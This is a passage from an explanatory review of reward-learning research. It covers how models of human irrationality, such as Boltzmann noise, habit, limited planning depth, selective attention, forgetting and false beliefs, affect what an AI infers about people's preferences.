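Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm that carried a coffee mug, keeping it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. The arm has too many possible movements to list, so the software compares each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. For single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent inferences than the other model across samples of up to 100 alternatives, but this advantage disappeared with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations,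 the other model was more consistent. They could not measure whether the inferences were accurate as well as consistent, because they did not have access to the participants' true rewards.

### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model also treats each error as independent of earlier ones. Once the observer knows the reward function, β and the current situation, the person's earlier actions don't change the prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give an example in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The model still predicts B with high confidence on the fifth day.

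Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but a person has one policy and keeps it, so each action is evidence about the next. In a simplified version, suppose B is worth 1 more than A, each commuter has a usual route that they take nine days in ten, and the usual route is A with probability 0.27. After four days on A, the forecast for A on the fifth day rises to 0.9. With independent errors and β = 1 it stays at 0.27.

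The effect on inferred preferences is even larger. Suppose the observer knows that one route is worth 1 more to the commuter than the other, but doesn't know which one. If errors are independent, the odds that the commuter prefers A are multiplied by 2.7 with each day on A, and reach 55 to 1 after four days. If all four choices come from one habit, they multiply the odds by only about 2.7 in total, and another hundred days on A would hardly add to that. An algorithm that assumes independent errors will therefore become certain that a stable bad habit is a preference.

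Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They represented the distribution over policies with a neural network that produces a different policy for each value of a random input. They then trained a second network on thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from the actions so far. On all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann model predicted real players no better than chance. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on data from human players, even though it had only a single game of less than three minutes to adapt to each player.

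They also trained artificial teammates on each model and paired them with a simulated human player. The teammates trained on the policy model consistently did better than those trained on the Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, giving them a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that teammates with memory may simply be hard to train.

In all these tests the reward was known, because everybody was trying to deliver soup. A consistent departure from the best policy therefore had to be a mistake. If the reward were unknown, a consistent departure could also reflect a preference. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference, but they left this to later work.

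### Measuring β

One way to separate β from the reward gap is to watch people pursue a reward the observer already knows. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) does this for different kinds of feedback, treating each kind as a Boltzmann choice from a set. Somebody who demonstrates a task chooses among all possible paths, somebody who stops a robot chooses when to stop it, and somebody who compares two paths chooses one of them. Developers use this same model of comparisons to train language models on human comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same framework to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections.

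People may be more reliable at some of these choices than others, but researchers often set β to 1 for all of them. Ghosal and colleagues instead gave each simulated person four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and picked the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β worked much better than β = 1 and nearly as well as the true β.

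Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 2. Under the true reward function, this slip has a probability of 0.27 if β is 1 but only 0.007 if β is 5, so an observer who assumes 5 will almost rule out the true reward function after seeing it. If the person never slips, the true reward function remains among the best explanations whatever β the observer assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β when no good estimate is available.

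They also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with people who undervalued the future and with people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, the inference was often much worse than with a correct model of the bias. For some extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann model reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but still failed to recover the reward, because many other reward functions fitted equally well.

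Seven real people then gave demonstrations and comparisons in a grid game whose slippery controls made demonstrating difficult. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request. When β is low, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, because a careless demonstrator may take a path that reveals nothing about the reward, while a comparison can offer two options that reveal something about it. The study is very small, and the method assumes that people pursue an assigned reward as reliably as their own.

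Even a well-measured β does not account for how hard the best action is to find. A chess player may face two positions in which the best move is better than every other move by the same amount. In one it captures an undefended queen, and in the other it wins a queen five moves later. The Boltzmann model predicts the same rate of error in both. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function of the situation, β(s), so that a person can be reliable in one position and erratic in another. But if β(s) can take any value in each position, the player's choices there again determine only the product of β(s) and the reward gap. A player who often misses the second queen may find the move hard to see or may not care much about winning the queen. Telling these explanations apart requires a theory of which positions are hard, such as one based on a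 limit to how many moves ahead the player looks.

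## Limits on how far people plan

A chess player who looks only three moves ahead will miss a five-move sequence that wins a queen, however much they want the queen. Researchers can model such a player as searching for a good move but stopping early. The amount of computation a person does before acting is called their inference budget.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives an example with two stars in a maze. A person walks to a blue star when it is the only one in reach, and to an orange star when both are easy to reach. In another maze, the best route to the orange star is no longer than before but is harder to find, and the person walks to the blue star. A perfect planner who always valued the stars the same way would not switch to blue. The Boltzmann model doesn't explain the switch either, because the routes are worth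 as much as before. Someone who can look only a few steps ahead would behave this way. An assistant that recognised this limit could tell the person at the start to go right for the orange star, whereas one that didn't might conclude that they had come to prefer blue.

### A hidden budget

Jacob and colleagues suppose that a person draws a budget $b$ before each action, runs a search for $b$ steps, and acts on the result. Some people tend to draw larger budgets than others. The observer can't see the budget, so they add up the probability of the action over every budget the person might have had:

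$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_b P(b \mid \text{person})\; \pi(a \mid s, R, b)$$

The last factor is the probability that someone with reward function $R$ chooses action $a$ after a search of $b$ steps. To fit the model, the observer looks for the reward function and the distribution of budgets that make the recorded actions most probable.

Suppose a chess player finds a winning move with probability 0.95 if they search far enough, and with probability 0.1, by luck, if they don't. They look one move ahead 60 per cent of the time and five moves ahead the rest of the time. They will take an undefended queen 95 per cent of the time, but find a five-move win only 44 per cent of the time, since 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.44. A player who cared little about queens would often leave the undefended one too, so comparing the two positions distinguishes a limited search budget from a different reward. A short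 search misses the five-move win with probability 0.9 and a long one with probability 0.05, so after a single miss the odds are 27 to 1 that the player looked only one move ahead.

This reasoning assumes that the queen is worth the same to the player in both positions. A dislike of searching would lead to the same choice in the maze, as it would at the station. The budget model can therefore estimate how far someone searched, but not whether they should have searched further.

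Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms to compute the sum over budgets with a single search. These algorithms work in small steps, build each step on the last, and have an answer ready whenever they stop. A search of 20 steps produces the answers for budgets 1 to 19 on the way, so the observer gets all 20 terms of the sum from 20 steps of work. Separate searches would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps.

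### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on five simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. An agent considered the positions it could reach within its budget, estimated the value of each from the exits' rewards and distances, and favoured moves that led to the best one. The budget model inferred both the rewards and the budgets from the agents' moves. It predicted 44 per cent of moves in new situations, compared with 20 per cent for the Boltzmann model and 16 per cent for a search with a fixed budget of 20. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the fitted β did not differ significantly between the five agents.

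These conditions were ideal because the agents actually followed the budget model. The other models were also weak baselines, since picking one of the four directions at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. Jacob and colleagues compared the inferred budgets with the true ones, but not the inferred rewards. They suggest that the budget model's remaining wrong predictions came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. If so, the model estimated the agents' limits much better than their preferences.

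The next test used 46,994 rounds of a game between human players. A speaker and a listener both see three colours, and the speaker describes one so that the listener can pick it. Here the budget is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with a budget of zero describes a purple patch as "purple". A speaker who reasons one step further may notice that another patch is also purple, and say "blue" so that the listener picks the bluer one. The Boltzmann version fixes the reasoning at one step and fits a β.

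The last test used human chess games from the website Lichess. Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about 6 million moves to suggest likely moves and evaluate positions. They modelled players as using Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a promising line of play, evaluates the position it leads to, and updates its estimates of the moves along the way. The budget is the number of positions the player examines. The competing model was a variant of the same search, rather than a Boltzmann model, and it fits how strongly players stick to their first instinct.

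| What the model predicts | Budgets fitted by | Budget model | Competing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: next move | Agent | 44% | 20% |
| Colours: the speaker's target | Players' skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours: the speaker's target | Difficulty of the round | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Colours: the listener's choice | Players' skill | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| Colours: the listener's choice | Difficulty of the round | 82.1% | 82.7% |
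| Chess: next move | Player's rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Chess: next move | Opponent's rating | 44.17% | 43.84% |
| Chess: next move | Time allowed | 44.15% | 43.61% |

The large advantage disappears with real people. The budget model did slightly better in chess, but slightly worse in the colour game whenever the researchers fitted budgets by difficulty. With budgets fitted this way, it did worse for the speaker's target than even a model with no reasoning about the other player, which scored 83.3 per cent.

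The inferred budgets are more interesting than the predictions. In the colour game, a budget of zero fitted the weakest pairs of players, while a mixture of literal speech and reasoning about the listener fitted stronger pairs. When the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty, this reasoning appeared only in the hardest rounds. In chess, the budgets grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. People with more time ought to search more, so the increase with time is some evidence that the budgets measure real thinking.

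But the chess model assumes that all players judge positions equally well. If strong players also judge positions better, the model can account for this only by giving them larger budgets. The players' goals in both games were also known in advance, to communicate a colour in one and to win in the other. The results therefore support the model as a measure of people's limits, but do not show how well it would recover unknown preferences from real behaviour.

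### Recognising a failed plan

An assistant often has to work out what somebody wants while they are still trying to get it. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans a little, acts on the plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. Each time the person plans, the model sets a random limit on how long they search, and very long searches are unlikely. The person mostly explores positions that seem to lie on a short path to the goal. The model still uses an exponential rule like Boltzmann's, but to determine which position the person thinks about next. Once they have a plan, they carry it out without slips.

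Suppose someone wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. They have one key, and two more lie elsewhere in the maze. They open the nearer door straight away and get stuck at the second. An observer who assumes full planning will reason that nobody who wanted the red gem would waste the key like that, and will start to think they want a yellow gem, which is now the only one they can still reach. An observer who allows for short searches will instead treat opening the first door as strong evidence that they want the red gem, because a person who judges distance without thinking about locks, and stops searching before the second door, would head straight for that gem.

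Alanqary and colleagues showed this case to volunteers, who recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew the agent could no longer reach it. The researchers' version of the planning model also identified the red gem at that point, while the Boltzmann model shifted towards the yellow gem as the goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make such inferences quickly by keeping a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every action, their algorithm gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted it and discards unlikely ones. It extends a plan only when the person's actions have gone beyond its end. In the gem mazes, this took an average of 0.86 seconds per action. A Boltzmann method that tried to calculate the value of every position beforehand averaged 154 seconds and didn't finish the calculation properly.

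For a stronger comparison, the researchers gave the Boltzmann method the paths in advance, so that it could concentrate on the positions that mattered. After a quarter of the actions in a gem maze, the planning model identified the right goal 74 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for this assisted method. After three quarters, the planning model was still at 74 per cent and the assisted method had reached 80. The planning model infers more from early actions because it treats a run of them as the result of one plan. The researchers simulated these paths, and used the planning model itself to generate the imperfect ones.

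Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried their method on 30 paths from each of five real people. After three quarters of the actions, it identified the correct gem out of three 79 per cent of the time, and the correct word out of five in a block-stacking task 73 per cent of the time. Both results are well above chance, but the researchers did not report how well the Boltzmann method did on the same people.

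Most of the human evidence concerns how people judge the goals of others. In a pilot with eight volunteers, the planning model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the assisted Boltzmann method. One path headed towards the yellow gem, then turned back to fetch a key for the blue one. The Boltzmann method still rated yellow as the more likely goal after the turn, because it treats undoing an earlier action as a fairly likely mistake.

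Alanqary and colleagues ran larger experiments, with 18 volunteers for the gem mazes and 27 for the word task after exclusions. Their model adds mistakes in carrying out a plan and, in the word task, confused goals. If an agent stacks the letters "paer", volunteers infer that it wants to spell "pear". The Boltzmann model gives "reap" a higher probability, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across all paths, the full model had correlations of 0.87 and 0.86 with the volunteers' judgments.

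The Boltzmann model did as well as a model of limited planning, or better, in some cases. It matched the volunteers slightly better when the only mistakes in a gem maze were slips of execution. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the word task, probably because correcting them took only one or two actions, so they looked much like slips. A model of limited planning has the clearest advantage when someone follows a bad plan for a long time or can't undo it.

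People can recognise someone's goal without knowing what went wrong. When Alanqary and colleagues asked volunteers about mistakes afterwards, 81 per cent had noticed them in the gem mazes and 70 per cent in the word task, but they correctly identified mistakes in carrying out a plan only 20 per cent of the time. An assistant with the same ability would know what the person wanted, but often not whether to offer advice about the plan or help carrying it out.

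Both models infer a person's goal from a short list, such as three gems. Getting stuck at a locked door isn't on the list, so the observer never considers that the person wanted to be there. Leaving it out is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The assumption is easy to accept in a game with gems, but harder to accept for a person whose possible goals nobody has listed.

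### How far people look ahead

Much evidence from psychology suggests that people cut their searches short, and Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) bring a lot of it together in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. In 2012, Quentin Huys and colleagues found that models with a limited search explained people's choices in a sequential task better than a model with a full search. People also tended to stop exploring a line of action once they met a large loss. Someone who does this will turn down a path that loses 100 and then gains 150 in favour of one that gains 20. An observer who assumes a full search would conclude that this person strongly dislikes losses, when they may never have seen the gain.

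How far ahead people plan varies with the circumstances. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues reported in 2016 that people plan less far ahead under time pressure. In their three-stage choice task, a mixture of planning depths fitted people's choices better than any single depth. Beyond the point where they stopped planning, people seemed to rely on values they had learned from past outcomes. Mattia Eluchans and colleagues found in 2025 that people adjust how far ahead they plan to the demands of the problem.

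Planning depth also varies between people. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied a four-in-a-row game and concluded in 2023 that players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. This agrees with the larger budgets that Jacob and colleagues inferred for stronger chess players. An observer may therefore see a beginner and an expert choose differently in the same position even though they want the same thing.

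Moves alone are indirect evidence of thinking. Frederick Callaway and colleagues developed a task in which the rewards along a branching path stay hidden until people click on them, so the clicks people make before choosing a route show which possibilities they considered. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated players to work out which versions of this task best reveal a person's planning horizon. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Callaway's group argued that people plan efficiently given their limits. If so, an observer could predict when a person will stop searching from the effort and benefits of continuing, instead of fitting a separate budget for every situation.

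### Limited horizons on real roads

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) applies a limited planning horizon to far more behaviour than any laboratory could collect. The modelled driver compares all possible routes for the next $H$ road segments and chooses among them noisily, then follows the single best route from there to the destination.

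To find the value of a position $s$, the method starts with $V_0(s)$, the total reward along the best route from there to the destination. It then applies the following step $H$ times, where $s'$ is the position that action $a$ leads to:

$$V_h(s) = \log \sum_a e^{R(s,a) + V_{h-1}(s')}$$

Suppose a junction has two onward routes, each worth −1. Beyond the horizon, only the best route counts, so the junction is worth −1. Within the horizon, it is worth −1 + log 2, or about −0.31, because a second good route makes it more attractive. The method becomes maximum-entropy IRL when the horizon $H$ is unlimited and assumes a perfect planner when $H$ is 0.

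This driver is less limited than the person in the gem maze, who couldn't see past the first door. The driver always knows the best route to the destination, and the horizon limits only how far ahead they compare the alternatives.

The limited-horizon method gave the most accurate routes with a horizon of 10 segments, and with that horizon it trained 70 per cent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may really plan in this mixed way, but did not test this. More stable training could also explain the accuracy, since maximum-entropy IRL often became unstable during training and the limited-horizon method did not.

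The gain in accuracy was also tiny. In nine test cities, the limited-horizon model exactly matched 50.3 per cent of car journeys, compared with 50.1 per cent for maximum-entropy IRL. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, it matched 55.6 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for the next-best method. Barnes and colleagues call these differences statistically significant, but they used a threshold of p < 0.122, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. The improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is relative to a hand-tuned system that adds penalties for things like U-turns to the travel time, so it is mostly evidence for learning rewards from behaviour and only weak evidence about how far drivers plan.

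The study also shows how an inferred reward can differ from a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large bonus for the gated segment, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. The bonus improves the recommended routes because it corrects the map's error, but it doesn't show that drivers prefer gated roads.

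Barnes and colleagues removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long before fitting their model, to filter out some of the drivers' own mistakes. This probably excluded many drivers who had missed a turning, along with any who had taken a long detour for pleasure. They acknowledge that the system still learned some rewards that don't reflect what users want. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so the routes partly reflect the app's recommendations.

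### Depth that changes with the situation

The Google Maps model uses the same horizon everywhere, although people seem to vary theirs. Kim and colleagues let it depend on the situation. They train several simulated people who share one reward function but count rewards over different numbers of steps, and who rely on a learned estimate for everything later. A separate network then looks at each situation and assigns a probability to each depth:

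$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h P(h \mid s)\; \pi_h(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the policy of the simulated person with depth $h$. The sum has the same form as in the budget model, except that the probabilities depend on the situation as well as the person. Unlike this cut-off, a discount factor shrinks distant rewards without reducing them to zero.

The method was tested on two video games. In one, 52 people tried to cross busy roads within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane motorway. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes it had not trained on.

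| Method | Crossing roads | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, no limit on planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing the planning depth to vary improved predictions in both games, but directly imitating people's actions predicted them even better. The method can still be useful because imitation can't explain what people wanted, but its model of planning misses regularities in what people do.

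Modelling the limit also changed the inferred preferences very little. The rewards learned with the limit had average correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86 with those from standard IRL, only slightly lower than the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. Kim and colleagues don't claim that either set is the participants' true reward function.

The inferred depth also may not measure how far people look ahead. The simulated people account for later rewards through their learned estimate. If that estimate were perfect, counting rewards over 2 steps or 10 would give the same assessment of an action on average, so the depth matters only because the estimate is imperfect. Near a vehicle, the model shifted towards shorter depths for pedestrians and longer ones for drivers.

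Kim and colleagues compared these shifts with questionnaires. More impulsive people showed larger shifts in both games, but the correlation was statistically significant only for drivers, and repeated training runs gave noticeably different shifts for the same drivers. More anxious pedestrians varied their depth less, though this correlation was no longer significant after controlling for how well people played. The researchers propose a more direct test: putting the same people under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth changes.

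## Limits on attention, memory and knowledge

A person who plans many steps ahead can still make mistakes if their beliefs about the world are wrong. A driver who hasn't noticed a patch of ice may choose the best route for a dry road. An observer who assumes the driver saw the ice may conclude that the driver doesn't mind skidding. Researchers try to avoid this error by modelling the driver as someone who plans well from incomplete or false beliefs about the road, and then inferring those beliefs from the driver's actions.

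### Choosing what to notice

Most models of planning assume that people have a complete description of the task but can search only a limited amount of it. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) propose that people simplify the description into a "construal" before they start planning. In their experiments, a construal is a subset of the objects that could affect the plan.

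The person works out the best plan $\pi_c$ for an imaginary world that contains only the objects in construal $c$, and then follows that plan in the real world. The value of the construal is

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan does in the real world and $|c|$ is the number of objects the person keeps in mind. Ho and colleagues call the model value-guided construal because the person tends to pick the construal with the highest value.

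Suppose someone crossing a room will lose 3 if they walk into the sofa and 0.5 if they brush against a plant. They can avoid either without any extra loss if they plan for it.

| Objects in mind | Loss while crossing | Cost of attention | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Plant | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Sofa | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Sofa and plant | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The best construal includes only the sofa, so the person brushes against the plant. An observer who assumes that the person took both objects into account when planning will conclude that they don't mind touching the plant. Whether brushing against it was a mistake depends on how much of a burden the effort of planning really is to them, as with the person at the station who may dislike searching.

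Ho and colleagues tested the model with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, in which participants moved a dot to a goal. The walls in the middle were the same in every maze, but the seven obstacles changed position. The model counts each step as a loss of 1, so an obstacle is worth keeping in mind if planning around it saves more than one step. After each of 12 mazes, 161 people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the model predicted they would keep in mind. The result was the same for another 162 people who could see the obstacles only until their first move, and so had to plan the whole route in advance.

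To test whether people simply notice whatever is near their route, the researchers designed four mazes in which obstacles far from the best route still determined which route was best. Afterwards, 78 people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and chose the one where it had been. The model predicted how accurate and how confident they were.

Looking at a maze or moving through it could also affect what people remember. Two control groups therefore did tasks that required no planning. One looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a path that a planner had taken. What these groups remembered did not fully account for what the planners remembered, and the model still explained part of the difference.

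In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people pointed at them with the mouse. The 167 people who did the original mazes and the 179 who did the new ones were more likely to look at the obstacles the model rated as useful, and looked at them for longer. This is more direct evidence than memory because it records what people examined while planning.

Ho and colleagues also compared their model, value-guided construal, with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal and how often a standard search algorithm would run into it. They combined all the predictors and removed one at a time. On all nine measures of attention, removing value-guided construal caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the path people took mattered more, so attention also depends partly on nearness to the path.

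The experiments are good evidence that people attend to what matters for their plan, but weaker evidence that they choose the best possible construal. The researchers' program found the best construal by making a separate plan for each of the 128 subsets of seven obstacles, which takes far more work than making one plan with all seven. People can't save effort that way, and Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good construals.

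In the ideal model, people also make only small mistakes of inattention, because the best construal already includes any object that would improve the plan by more than 1 if noticed. Explaining why a driver overlooks dangerous ice therefore requires something that pulls the driver's attention away from what matters.

### Inferring what a driver overlooks

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add such biases to the model. Their example is a driver from North Dakota, who may have learned to watch for ice, and one from southern California, who may tend to ignore it. The probability that a driver who starts in situation $s$ adopts construal $C$ is

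$$P_\lambda(C \mid s) \propto e^{\text{VOR}(s,C) + \sum_i \lambda_i n_i(C)}$$

where $n_i(C)$ is the number of objects of kind $i$ in the construal. A negative weight $\lambda_i$ makes the driver more likely to ignore that kind of object, and a positive one makes them more likely to notice it.

The observer sees the driver's route but not the construal behind it, so has to add up the probability of the route over every construal the driver might have had:

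$$P(\text{route} \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P_\lambda(C \mid s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The product is the probability that a driver with construal $C$ would take all the actions in the route. Attention-aware inverse planning searches for the weights $\lambda$ that make the observed routes most probable. The sum over construals works like the one over hidden search budgets, except that the driver draws one construal at the start and keeps it for the whole drive.

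Banerjee and colleagues first tested this on small grid roads. A driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the drive. Ice carries no penalty, but a car on it slips sideways with probability 0.4 and may hit something. On their example road, a driver with a weight of −10 for ice drives over one of two patches, while a driver with a weight of −100 drives over both and risks hitting the parked cars.

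They then simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and generated 125 drives for each across 25 roads. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars, where the bias was also least likely to cause a mistake. Banerjee and colleagues explain that parked cars matter too much for the bias to have much effect. A driver who overlooks a car directly in their way loses about 200, because they crash and also miss the reward for reaching the goal. A weight of −50 is too small to offset this, so a driver with that weight notices the car as reliably as an unbiased one. A biased driver may ignore a car that is out of the way, but this doesn't change their route. Hitting a cone loses the driver only 10, so the bias can determine whether they see a cone in their way.

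Standard IRL can't always describe an inattentive driver as an attentive one with unusual tastes. Banerjee and colleagues found a road where it failed. They generated 100 drives by a driver who tended to ignore ice, and gave the IRL method the true rewards. The method could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's β, rate of random actions and discount factor. The original driver used two patches of ice between cones about equally often. The best-fitting IRL driver mostly used the first patch, behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

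This failure depends on the bonuses being simple. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation shows that a reward function with a separate number for each action in each position can match how often any driver takes each action. The result is therefore evidence against the driver liking ice only if the observer assumes that such preferences are simple.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Computing a new plan for each construal would have been too slow, so they hid vehicles from a neural network that could already drive. In one motorway scene, the network drove almost normally when they showed it only the car it had to overtake. When they showed it only a car behind it, it drove straight towards its goal and crashed.

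In these scenes, each construal contained a single vehicle, and the biases concerned where that vehicle was and how it was moving. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different biases. They report that the method reliably recovered each driver's weights from 80 nine-second drives, about 12 minutes of driving.

In all these tests the observer knew the rewards. The surrounding traffic in the Waymo scenes copied the movements of real vehicles, but the drivers under study were simulated using the model's own assumptions, and the researchers did not fit the model to any human driving. The results show that an observer who knows what a driver wants could in principle work out what the driver overlooks, but not that an observer could infer both from the same drives.

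### Forgetting

People can also act on false beliefs because they have forgotten what they saw. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone who looks for a mislaid phone in several seemingly irrelevant places because they misremember where they left it. Each place is sensible to check given what the person remembers.

In their model, the person stores what they see and do, and a memory process then corrupts the record. A parameter θ sets how quickly it decays. The person uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state of the world is, given only what they still remember, and calls on this belief $\tilde b$ to choose an action:

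$$\pi(a \mid \tilde b) \propto e^{\beta Q_\theta(\tilde b, a)}$$

The values $Q_\theta$ are those of someone with that decay rate, so the person takes their own forgetfulness into account.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the effects of forgetting with a simulated person in a T-shaped maze. The person can visit a room that contains an object, and then has to walk to the arm of the T that has a matching object. At every step, the person forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. With perfect memory, they look once and go straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4 they stay in the room to collect more sightings, and at θ = 0.7 they may forget on the way and go back to check. Someone who immediately forgets everything guesses without visiting the room.

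Staying longer makes sense for a forgetful person. If the chance of forgetting at each step, θ, is 0.4, the person will remember a single sighting three steps later with probability 0.6³, or 22 per cent. Three such sightings raise the chance of remembering at least one to 52 per cent. An observer who assumed perfect memory would have to treat the extra time as random noise or as a sign that the person likes the room.

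To infer θ, the observer considers 11 possible decay rates and keeps a collection of simulated memories for each. After every action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates each simulated memory with the latest observation and randomly deletes sightings at the rate it is testing.
2. It works out what a person with that memory would believe, and how likely they would be to take the action just observed.
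3. It gives more weight to the memories and decay rates that made the action likely.

This method, called a nested particle filter, uses a fixed number of simulated memories, so the work per update grows only in proportion to the number of past steps. Considering every possible history of memories would soon become impossible, because the number of histories grows very rapidly as the person takes more steps.

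In simulations, the average error in the estimate of θ fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, a rate of 0.6 remained plausible for some time because the two lead to similar actions. The conditions were favourable because the observer knew the person's goal, the layout of the maze and the rule by which memories decay. Zhu and colleagues did not test the method on people.

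They also used the estimates to train an assistant that could remind the person of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them which way to go. The assistant learned to leave people with good memories mostly alone and to give moderately forgetful people both kinds of help, often just before the final turn. For people with decay rates of 0.9 or more it relied on directions, because they would probably forget a reminder immediately. An estimate of β alone would show that all these people make errors, but not which of them a reminder would help.

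### False beliefs about what actions do

Suppose a person steers a cart with two buttons. The right button sends it to a book and the left one to a cup, and the person presses right. They may want the book, or they may want the cup and wrongly think the buttons are swapped. If the thing they want is worth 1 more to them than the other and β is 2, they press right with probability 0.88 in both cases, so the action doesn't distinguish the false belief from the different reward.

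Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the facts, but Owain Evans and colleagues allowed for false beliefs in a 2016 model of "ignorant, inconsistent agents". An observer can test for a false belief by giving the person a task with a known reward, such as fetching a cup.

| Explanation | Presses right when choosing freely | Presses right when asked for the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the book, understands the buttons | 0.88 | 0.12 |
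| Wants the cup, thinks the buttons are reversed | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If the person presses right when asked for the cup, the odds in favour of the false belief increase by a factor of 7.4. An assistant could then swap the buttons so that the person gets what they want. But if the person understood the buttons and wanted the book, the swap would send the cart to the cup.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turn this idea into a general method. They assume that people follow the Boltzmann model, but with values that depend on what they believe their actions do:

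$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $T$ is the person's belief about which situation $s'$ will follow, and $V(s')$ is the value of being in that situation. The belief may differ from the true probabilities. The method first uses people's actions in tasks with known rewards to find the beliefs that make those actions most probable. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the same people want in other tasks.

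One known task may not be enough, because the person might believe that every action leads straight to the target, and then nothing they did would count as a mistake. This explains almost as little as Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner. Using several tasks with different targets helps to rule it out, because one set of beliefs then has to explain the person's behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people expect each action to have the real effect of one of the available actions, as when someone mixes up buttons.

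Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who moved around a grid of 49 squares with mislabelled buttons. The inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of known tasks grew. Standard IRL, which assumed that the users understood the buttons, failed to learn the right rewards but succeeded when given the inferred beliefs. Inferring beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first. They note that this agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

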